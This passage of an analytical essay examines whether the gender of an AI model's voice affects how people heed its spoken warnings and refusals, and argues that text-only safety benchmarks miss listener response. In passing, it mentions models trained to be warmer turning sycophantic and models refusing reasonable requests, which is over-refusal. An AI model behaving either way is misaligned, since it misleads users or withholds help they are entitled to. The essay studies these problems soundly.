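Some researchers want designers to challenge gender stereotypes rather than just avoid them. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) recommends humanoid robots that defy expectations, such as a male housecleaning robot. In the medicine case, a female voice could refuse the higher dose firmly, or a male voice could sound caring. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that robots that break gender norms can seem more credible, so designers may be able to promote equality without giving up authority.

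In a less encouraging experiment from the same work, the robot head Furhat's apparent gender did not affect people's first impressions, but it did affect their impressions after they had seen the robot discuss and challenge gender stereotypes. The change depended on the observer's gender, the gender of the person the robot was talking to and the stereotype under discussion. A designer would struggle to predict from these results how someone with a sore knee would react to a firm female voice.

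If role congruity theory is right, some users will resist the female voice more than they would a male one. Those users would face a greater risk of bleeding for the sake of a social benefit they had not agreed to pursue. But if users resist female voices no more than male ones, this option does them no harm.

### Letting the user choose

In 2024, Google Assistant offered 12 voices, Siri had a few in various accents, and Alexa let people change how fast it spoke (Pias, 2024). Letting users choose a voice accommodates differences that no single default can. The woman in Pakistan could pick a female voice, and someone with hearing loss could pick the one they hear best.

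Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, object to offering a choice between male and female voices when the agents otherwise behave identically. They describe a team that had given an AI event facilitator a male voice. A faculty member asked whether the team could offer a female voice as an alternative. Brennan and Cheong argue that gender would then be the only basis for choosing, which would invite organisers to decide which gender they prefer to hear in that role. The choice could also make identical agents seem to have different personalities.

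The argument is strongest when a menu offers one male and one female voice. It is weaker for a menu of 12 voices that also differ in accent and clarity, because users then have other reasons to prefer one. It also seems to overlook people who have a sensible reason to choose by gender, such as a woman who wants to discuss menstruation with a female-sounding assistant. Brennan and Cheong present a design case study, not an experiment, so they don't show that a toggle changes how people treat the agent.

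Brennan and Cheong propose making any second agent a distinct character with its own personality. They acknowledge that this could make things worse if designers make the female character warmer or more deferential. They cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A warm female character might therefore give in and suggest a higher dose. Every character should refuse the same requests, however different the characters sound.

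Giving users a choice could also make them less critical. *Unveiling the nature of generative AI customization* (Lee, Hua and Alayoubi) suggests that customising an AI may make it seem more credible and so reduce users' intention to check facts. An experiment in *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth* (Snyder, Mendu and colleagues, 2023) suggests the opposite for voices matched to the user. A voice assistant gave 401 people misinformation about COVID-19. Some could customise the personality of its voice, while the researchers matched others with a voice like their own.

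NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* describes a study in which researchers expected misinformation to be more convincing in a voice similar to the user's. Instead, matching seemed to make people resist the misinformation, and as many as 38% of unvaccinated people moved towards vaccination. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people listen more carefully to a voice like their own. If so, a matched voice could help users notice whether the reason for a warning is good or bad. But the researchers matched personality, not gender, only 27% of participants were unvaccinated, and Sundar wants the result replicated before anyone applies it.

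People probably choose a voice with music and timers in mind, long before they need a warning. One person's choice may also determine the voice everyone else in the household hears.

### Keeping the voice and changing the message

An assistant's message seems to affect people more than its voice. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed eight fictional patients, choosing from three options each time. An AI voice then confirmed or contradicted their choice, and they chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed.

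In half the cases, the voice was human-like, with audible breaths and hesitations, and in the other half, flat and machine-like. People found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but the voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant changed their mind after about 45% of contradictions in the human-like voice and 42% in the machine-like one. With 162 contradictions in each voice, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

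Goodman's study of medical advice gives some support for concentrating on a message's content. Adults over 65 said they were more likely to follow advice to seek immediate care (6.37 out of 7) than advice to treat themselves at home (5.59). This 0.78-point gap was three times the gap between the most and least relied-on voices (0.26). For younger adults, however, the type of advice made a difference of only 0.21.

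In the medicine case, the warning should name both medicines, the risk of bleeding and what to do. The refusal should be direct but polite, with a reason and the pharmacist's number. Warning the user earlier could help even more. If the assistant already knows that the user takes warfarin, it could warn them when they add ibuprofen to a shopping list, before they have bought it and are in pain.

This option leaves the assistant's gender unchanged, so it does nothing about the stereotypes that a default female voice may reinforce. Effective wording can also make bad advice more persuasive. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues scripted the AI to contradict people whether or not they were right, and they warn that a real system could talk a user out of a correct diagnosis. They recommend that health assistants express uncertainty and prompt users to consider alternatives. A vague warning might not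 stop anyone, but the home assistant could check that it had heard "warfarin" correctly and then warn plainly.

### Using a distinct alert for danger

The assistant could also stop sounding like a person when there is danger. The robotics company Savioke, for example, made its delivery robot Relay beep instead of talk. Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* reports that in the company's early experiments, people expected talking robots to answer questions and do more advanced tasks. An alert that doesn't sound like a person might also seem less like a subordinate giving orders.

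But a beep can't convey which two medicines are dangerous together. A short tone followed by a flat, machine-like voice would keep the words and still distinguish the warning from ordinary conversation. The diagnosis experiment gives some reason to think people would still listen. Participants rated its machine-like voice near the midpoint between male and female. However, the researchers had made it by lowering the pitch of a voice called Katja, so some listeners may still have heard a woman.

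The alert would suit the warning better than the refusal. A user who asks for a higher dose and hears an alarm may feel that the assistant is treating them as a threat, and people already dislike refusals that seem too harsh. The assistant could return to its usual voice to refuse and offer to call the pharmacist. It should also keep the alert for serious risks, or users will learn to ignore the sound. An alert about medicines may also reveal what the user takes to everyone in the room. One participant in the menstrual-health study preferred text because she would hesitate to talk about her problems aloud.

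### Whether to use a stereotype for safety

Suppose tests showed that users were more likely to accept the refusal from a male voice because they expect men to have authority. Using that voice might prevent some cases of serious bleeding. But it would also give users another example of a man having the final word, which might make it harder for a female pharmacist to say no to them.

Schiebinger warns of a vicious circle in which people treat robots as they treat other people and may then treat people as they treat robots. Robohub's *Robots should not be gendered* argues that gendered robots risk carrying sexism into machines and deepening the objectification of real women. Perugia and Lisy consider gendered design usually redundant. On these views, a designer who exploits a stereotype to protect a user harms people who never use the assistant.

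Shahnawaz and colleagues defend working within existing norms. They acknowledge that a private, female-seeming chatbot may reinforce the idea that women should not discuss menstruation openly. But they argue that designers can't quickly undo patriarchy and shouldn't tell women to live differently to suit a design. Their chatbot let women question family myths, which they might not otherwise have been able to do.

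A woman's preference for discussing her body with someone female is about privacy, and an assistant can respect it without implying that women know more or less than men. A male voice that makes refusals more effective, by contrast, would work by exploiting a belief that men deserve more obedience. The user might reject that belief if asked, and probably wouldn't know that the designer was relying on it.

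Rejecting a gender-stereotyped voice or appearance reduces safety only if the stereotype makes people more likely to heed warnings or refusals. Experiments have not yet established that it does, so the loss of safety is hypothetical. The social harm of using the stereotype is also unproven, but a company could measure the effect on safety much sooner than anyone could measure a change in how people treat women.

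Even if a voice does make people more likely to heed correct warnings, it will probably make them more likely to heed mistaken ones too. If the assistant misheard the name of a medicine and wrongly warned against it, some users might stop taking one they need.

*User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021) found that people can trust a voice even when they have reason to doubt it. In the study, 112 people asked a simulated smart speaker health questions. When told that the assistant had been right only 45% of the time, they gave a young female voice an average trust score of 65 out of 100. The young male, older male and older female voices scored between 45 and 55. Gender had no overall effect on trust, and the study used only one voice of each kind, so something other than age or gender may explain the young female voice's higher score.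 But a company that chose this voice because users trusted it most could end up with the one least likely to make them check a doubtful answer.

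## What safety evaluations miss when they test only text

The usual safety tests score the words an assistant produces but don't measure how people react to them, so a company would learn little from them about which voice makes its warnings work best. If an assistant already gives the right warning almost every time, a modest difference in how many people heed it could matter more than any further improvement in the words.

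### What refusal benchmarks score

A refusal benchmark is a set of requests for a model, with a rule for deciding whether each reply counts as a refusal. *From Intent to Action* (2026), which concerns spoken commands in cars, reviews the best-known ones. HarmBench tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests when someone attacks their safeguards, and SORRY-Bench tests refusals across many categories of unsafe request. Other benchmarks test for over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks dangerous. These benchmarks mainly test whether the model was right to answer or refuse.

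Some safety evaluations give a refusal the same score however the assistant delivers it. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that can produce images as well as text, searches the first 20 characters of each reply for a list of phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". Researchers checked by hand that the list caught every refusal the models wrote. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that listen to audio refuse harmless requests, uses a second model to score each reply 1 if it expresses a refusal and 0 if it doesn't.

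Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, consider refusal rates too narrow a measure because a model may refuse without understanding the danger, or understand it and help anyway. Their benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant in smart glasses, each with a few seconds of video from the wearer's point of view. They also asked each model what the user intended, who could get hurt and how.

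The researchers chose this kind of assistant because its replies directly affect what people physically do. Yet they converted spoken replies to text before scoring them, and nobody acted on the replies. They also counted a warning as a refusal if it withheld the harmful help, so their main score doesn't distinguish such warnings from outright refusals.

Test results show that using speech instead of text can change what a model says. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gave unsafe replies to 66.2% of requests in text and 72.9% in speech, though the rates for several other models differed little between the two. A Gemini model that replied aloud gave unsafe replies to 50.1% of requests that endangered the user and 42.2% of those that endangered someone else in view.

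### Tests of voice models

AI companies publish system cards or model cards that describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company converted written test prompts into speech, played them to the model and scored only the text of its answers, except where the sound itself was the concern. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the text tests and 93% of the audio tests.

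OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4o behaved consistently with different users, by playing it 27 human voices of both genders and many nationalities. Because the assistant always replied in one voice, called Shimmer, the test could not show whether people treat the model differently when it sounds like a man or a woman.

OpenAI built new tests for the voice models it launched in July 2026. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the main model scored 0.97 for safe replies to real users' prompts about illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor. On self-harm, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old one had handled badly.

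When GPT-Live's safeguards detect something unsafe, they can interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support in text or end the conversation. A spoken safety message works only if the user heeds it, but GPT-Live's system card doesn't test how listeners respond to one in any of the nine voices users can choose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) describes other evaluations, in which people judged how pleasant and fluent the conversations were and which model they preferred. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a later card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the first card's July results may not describe the newest version.

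Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card for another voice model, also reports no test of whether listeners heed what the model tells them. It gives scores for following spoken instructions, reasoning about recordings and completing travel bookings. Specialist teams checked whether the model kept to Google's safety policies.

Companies have measured how listeners respond when they feared that a model would be too persuasive. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races to compare GPT-4o's voice with human voices. The AI's recorded clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. Little of the effect remained a week later. The survey measured hypothetical party preference, and the GPT-4o system card does not compare male and female assistant voices.

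*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine written-chat experiments that Google researchers ran with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. A model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers recorded changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, including what they did with money. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Similarly, the number of correct warnings a model gives may be a poor guide to how many people it protects.

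### From correct warnings to harm averted

Let *r* be the share of dangerous cases in which an assistant gives the right warning, and *h* the share of those warnings that people heed in a given presentation. The share of cases averted is *r* × *h*. A text-only test can estimate *r* but not *h*. The figures below are invented and are for 10,000 dangerous cases.

| | Right warning given (*r*) | Warnings heeded (*h*) | Cases averted |
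|---|---|---|---|
| First voice | 95% | 60% | 5,700 |
| Second voice | 95% | 55% | 5,225 |
| Second voice, perfect warnings | 100% | 55% | 5,500 |

A text-only test would score the first two assistants equally and the third highest, even though the third averts 200 fewer cases than the first. Switching from the second voice to the first averts 475 more cases, while perfecting the second assistant's warnings averts only 275 more, because they were already highly reliable. With these figures, raising the rate at which people heed warnings by about three percentage points would avert as many additional cases as perfecting the warnings.

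An unreliable assistant, by contrast, gains more from better warnings than from a better voice. If *r* were 50%, the better voice would avert 250 more cases, but perfecting the warnings in the second voice would avert 2,750 more. The Gemini model that Han and colleagues tested aloud gave unsafe replies to 46.2% of all requests. These were harmful requests rather than ordinary hazards, but a developer whose model fails this often should improve what it says before changing its voice.

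The formula assumes that nobody would have stopped without a warning. If 20% would have, perfecting the warnings averts only 175 more cases, because 100 of the 500 people who previously got no warning would have stopped anyway. The better voice still averts 475 more, since it affects only people who get a warning.

The formula also treats *r* and *h* as independent, although changing one may change the other. A developer could raise *r* by having the assistant warn about everything, but users might then become less attentive, as pilots seem to have done when engineers added more beeps to the F-100. If *r* rose from 95% to 100% and *h* fell from 60% to 55%, the assistant would avert 200 fewer cases, even though its score on a text-only test would improve.

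### Why refusals need a different model

A warning that the user ignores achieves nothing, but a refusal can prevent harm even when the user doesn't accept it, because someone who keeps asking for a dangerous recipe may never get it. The formula for refusals therefore needs a third quantity, *s*, the share of people who don't heed a refusal but still get what they wanted by rephrasing the request, trying another chatbot or searching the web, out of all those who don't heed it. If *r* is now the share of dangerous requests that the assistant refuses, the share averted is *r* × (1 − (1 − *h*) × *s*).

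The next table uses the same values of *r* and *h* as before. The last column shows the benefit of refusing every dangerous request in the voice that 55% of people heed.

| Share of persistent users who succeed (*s*) | Averted if 60% heed | Averted if 55% heed | Gain from better voice | Gain from perfect refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0 | 500 |
| 20% | 8,740 | 8,645 | 95 | 455 |
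| 100% | 5,700 | 5,225 | 475 | 275 |

A text-only test captures almost everything that matters when nobody can get the refused information elsewhere, because heeding the refusal then makes no difference. If the information is available to everyone, a refusal works only as well as a warning. With these figures, the better voice helps more than perfect refusals only if over 70% of persistent users find the information elsewhere. A company should therefore worry more about the voice that refuses to suggest a higher dose of ibuprofen, when the user already has the tablets, than about the voice that refuses to explain how to make a rare poison.

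Most studies of refusals can't measure *h* or *s*. Nahar and colleagues wrote their AI system's answers in advance, so participants could not rephrase a question and try again. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees turned to Gemini after ChatGPT's refusals, which a benchmark of ChatGPT alone would have counted as successes.

Heeding a refusal is also not always good. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites evidence that models may decline to help people get around a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. The formula covers only dangerous requests, so a full account would subtract the harm done when refusals lead people to give up reasonable aims.

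### A benchmark that includes people's ratings

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tried to score both safety and people's reactions to refusals. Their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, released in December 2025, simulates a person giving a robot orders, some of them dangerous. The robot can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or suggest a safer alternative. The simulated person's trust rises or falls with what the robot does.

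The researchers surveyed 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to make the simulated person more realistic. Each participant read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor asking a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. For each scenario, they rated one of three responses, chosen at random, on several seven-point scales.

| Response | Example | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
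| Obeys | Lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Refuses with empathy | Worries that someone could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Refuses constructively | Offers to fetch a dolly instead | 6.20 |

In the survey, people clearly trusted a robot more when it refused a dangerous order than when it obeyed. But the survey can't show that empathy or a helpful suggestion increased their trust, because nobody rated a plain refusal. Every request was obviously risky, so nobody rated a mistaken refusal either. Participants only read about the robot, so it had no voice, body or gender.

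The ratings also leave out what the supervisor does after a refusal, which might be to wait for the dolly or to lift the crate without the robot's help. The simulation records harm only when the robot obeys a risky order and something goes wrong, so a refused order can never lead to an injury. This amounts to assuming that *s* is zero in the formula for refusals.

Even so, the benchmark illustrates why safety and people's reactions need separate scores. In the harder tests, robots trained by two methods caused harm on a similar share of risky orders (8.3% and 8.9%), but the simulated person's trust averaged 0.58 out of 1 for one and 0.46 for the other. The researchers calculated trust with equations that raise it when a refusal includes an explanation. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that trust, empathy and blame are proxies for whether people accept a robot's decision or cooperate with it,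 and they plan to use video and real robots in later work.

### Why transcripts give the wrong answer

A developer is unlikely to be able to replace an experiment by sorting spoken warnings in transcripts of real conversations by wording and comparing how many users stopped after each kind. Damann, Knox and Lucas (2024) explain why in *A Framework for Studying Causal Effects of Speech Style*. They studied political speeches, but their argument applies to speech in general.

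Speakers change their delivery to suit their words, and delivery has its own effect on listeners. A researcher who looks only at the transcript will attribute some of the delivery's effect to the words. The estimate of the words' effect will be right only if listeners don't respond to delivery or speakers don't vary it with what they say.

Suppose an assistant gives blunt warnings in an urgent tone and polite ones in a calm tone. 60% of users stop after the blunt warnings and 50% after the polite ones. The tone alone could account for this difference, but an evaluator who read only the transcripts would probably attribute it to the wording. If so, a developer who made the polite warnings blunt but kept the calm tone would not get more users to stop.

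Adding a simple measure of the voice, such as average pitch, doesn't solve the problem. Damann and colleagues point out that speakers who raise their pitch also tend to change their volume and other aspects of their delivery. Researchers who included only pitch in their analysis would attribute the effects of those other changes to pitch as well.

In one experiment, 773 voters compared pairs of clips in which Barack Obama or Mitt Romney used the same or nearly the same words on different occasions. In one pair, Obama spoke identical words about putting Americans back to work, once deliberately and once emphatically. Among people who saw the videos, 72% thought the emphatic version was more consistent with strong leadership. For another pair, with slightly different wording, people who read the transcripts had no significant preference, but people who heard the recordings were 40 percentage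 points more likely to choose the livelier one as more inspiring.

These results show that delivery can matter even when the words are the same, but they probably exaggerate how much it matters in ordinary listening. Participants had to choose between two versions side by side, which makes a subtle difference easier to notice. They also only reported impressions of a politician and didn't have to act on what they heard.

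In the second experiment, five men and five women read six political scripts in four styles each. The researchers then altered the pitch and volume to produce 960 recordings. On average, listeners were more willing to vote for the male speakers. But Damann and colleagues warn that ten speakers allow only limited conclusions about gender, however many recordings each one makes. The women also seem to have changed their delivery more than the men when asked to sound lively.

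A refusal benchmark can still measure *r* correctly, because a transcript is enough to check whether the assistant said the right words. But its score doesn't estimate how well those words work when someone hears them.

### Designing a test with listeners

A good test would use identical words in every voice and randomly assign each participant to one voice. Researchers could run it as an online game that pays a bonus for completing a series of steps. Partway through, an assistant warns aloud that the next step will ruin the work. Stopping means losing some progress, so people have a reason to ignore the warning, as they would if warned halfway through cleaning a bathroom.

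Some of the warnings should be mistaken, to check that a voice doesn't simply make people more obedient. Participants would lose part of their bonus for ignoring a correct warning or heeding a mistaken one. The comparison between voices should rely mainly on each person's first warning, because someone who has just lost money by heeding a mistaken warning will probably trust the next one less.

The main outcome should be whether people stop when warned, rather than what they think of the warning, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour. The researchers should wait until the end to ask participants what gender they heard, and should base the main comparison on the assigned voices.

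A second task could test refusals. The assistant would decline to help a participant break a rule of the game, but the participant could switch with one click to another assistant that would agree. The researchers could estimate both *h* and *s* by recording who gives up, who repeats the request and who switches. They could also count insults.

The researchers should register their plan before collecting data, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did for all four of its experiments. The plan should name the main comparison, the number of participants and the grounds for excluding anyone. Otherwise readers may suspect that the findings are due to chance, as they may with the small experiment with Bob and Alice.

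### How many people the test would need

Suppose 60% of people heed a warning in one gender of voice and 55% in the other. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

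The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold, the terms in brackets reflect how much individual responses vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The whole experiment would need about 3,060 people. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple that number, because the formula squares the difference.

Finding out whether the effect of voice differs between men and women by the same five points would take about four times as many participants, or 12,200. The researchers would have to estimate the effect separately for men and for women, using half the sample for each, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

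These figures hold only if all voices of the same gender are equally effective. If they vary, researchers need enough voices as well as enough listeners, which is also why one voice per gender is never enough. The table uses a standard deviation of three percentage points for how often people heed different voices of the same gender.

| Different voices per gender | Listeners needed per gender |
|---|---|
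| 5 | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 3,500 |
| 20 | About 2,100 |
| 50 | About 1,700 |

An experiment with five voices per gender would not reach 80% power even with a million listeners, because chance differences between the voices would be too large. Making a male and a female version of each original voice would help.

A large company could manage the cost. If each session took ten minutes and participants were paid $12 an hour, 12,200 participants would cost about $24,000, plus recruitment fees and the cost of building the game. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than 10,000 people for their experiments on manipulation.

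### The case for testing only text

If a voice's gender has almost no effect on whether people heed the assistant, text-only tests lose little by ignoring it. Every voice would then have the same *h*, and the assistant with the highest *r* would also avert the most harm. This is a realistic possibility, because the phone experiment with 4,300 people found no overall difference in persuasion between male and female voices. A difference of half a percentage point in heeding would change the outcome in only about 48 of 10,000 cases, while perfecting the warnings would change it in 275.

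Text tests also have practical advantages. A developer can run thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them after every update, while an experiment with listeners takes weeks. The money for a listener test could instead pay for finding dangerous requests that a model still answers. Even a developer who cares about listeners might do better to study wording. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, the type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variance in how people judged chatbots' replies ethically, a far larger effect than any study has reliably linked to an assistant's gender.

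This is a good argument against testing the gender of the voice alone or repeating such a test for every new model. It is a weaker argument against testing with listeners at all, because text-only tests also miss warnings that are too quiet, come too late or get cut off. A single experiment could vary wording, timing and voice together. Every participant would count towards all three main comparisons, so including male and female voices would add little cost.

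Showing that the effect is near zero would also take a large experiment. If a test with 1,530 people per group found no difference, its margin of error would still be about 3.5 percentage points. A true difference of that size would change the outcome in about 330 of 10,000 cases, which is more than the gain from perfecting the warnings. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 people per group.

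A company could get samples that large by randomly varying the default voice in its own product. More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI. But the company would hear only what users said next, so it couldn't tell whether someone who fell silent after a warning had heeded it.
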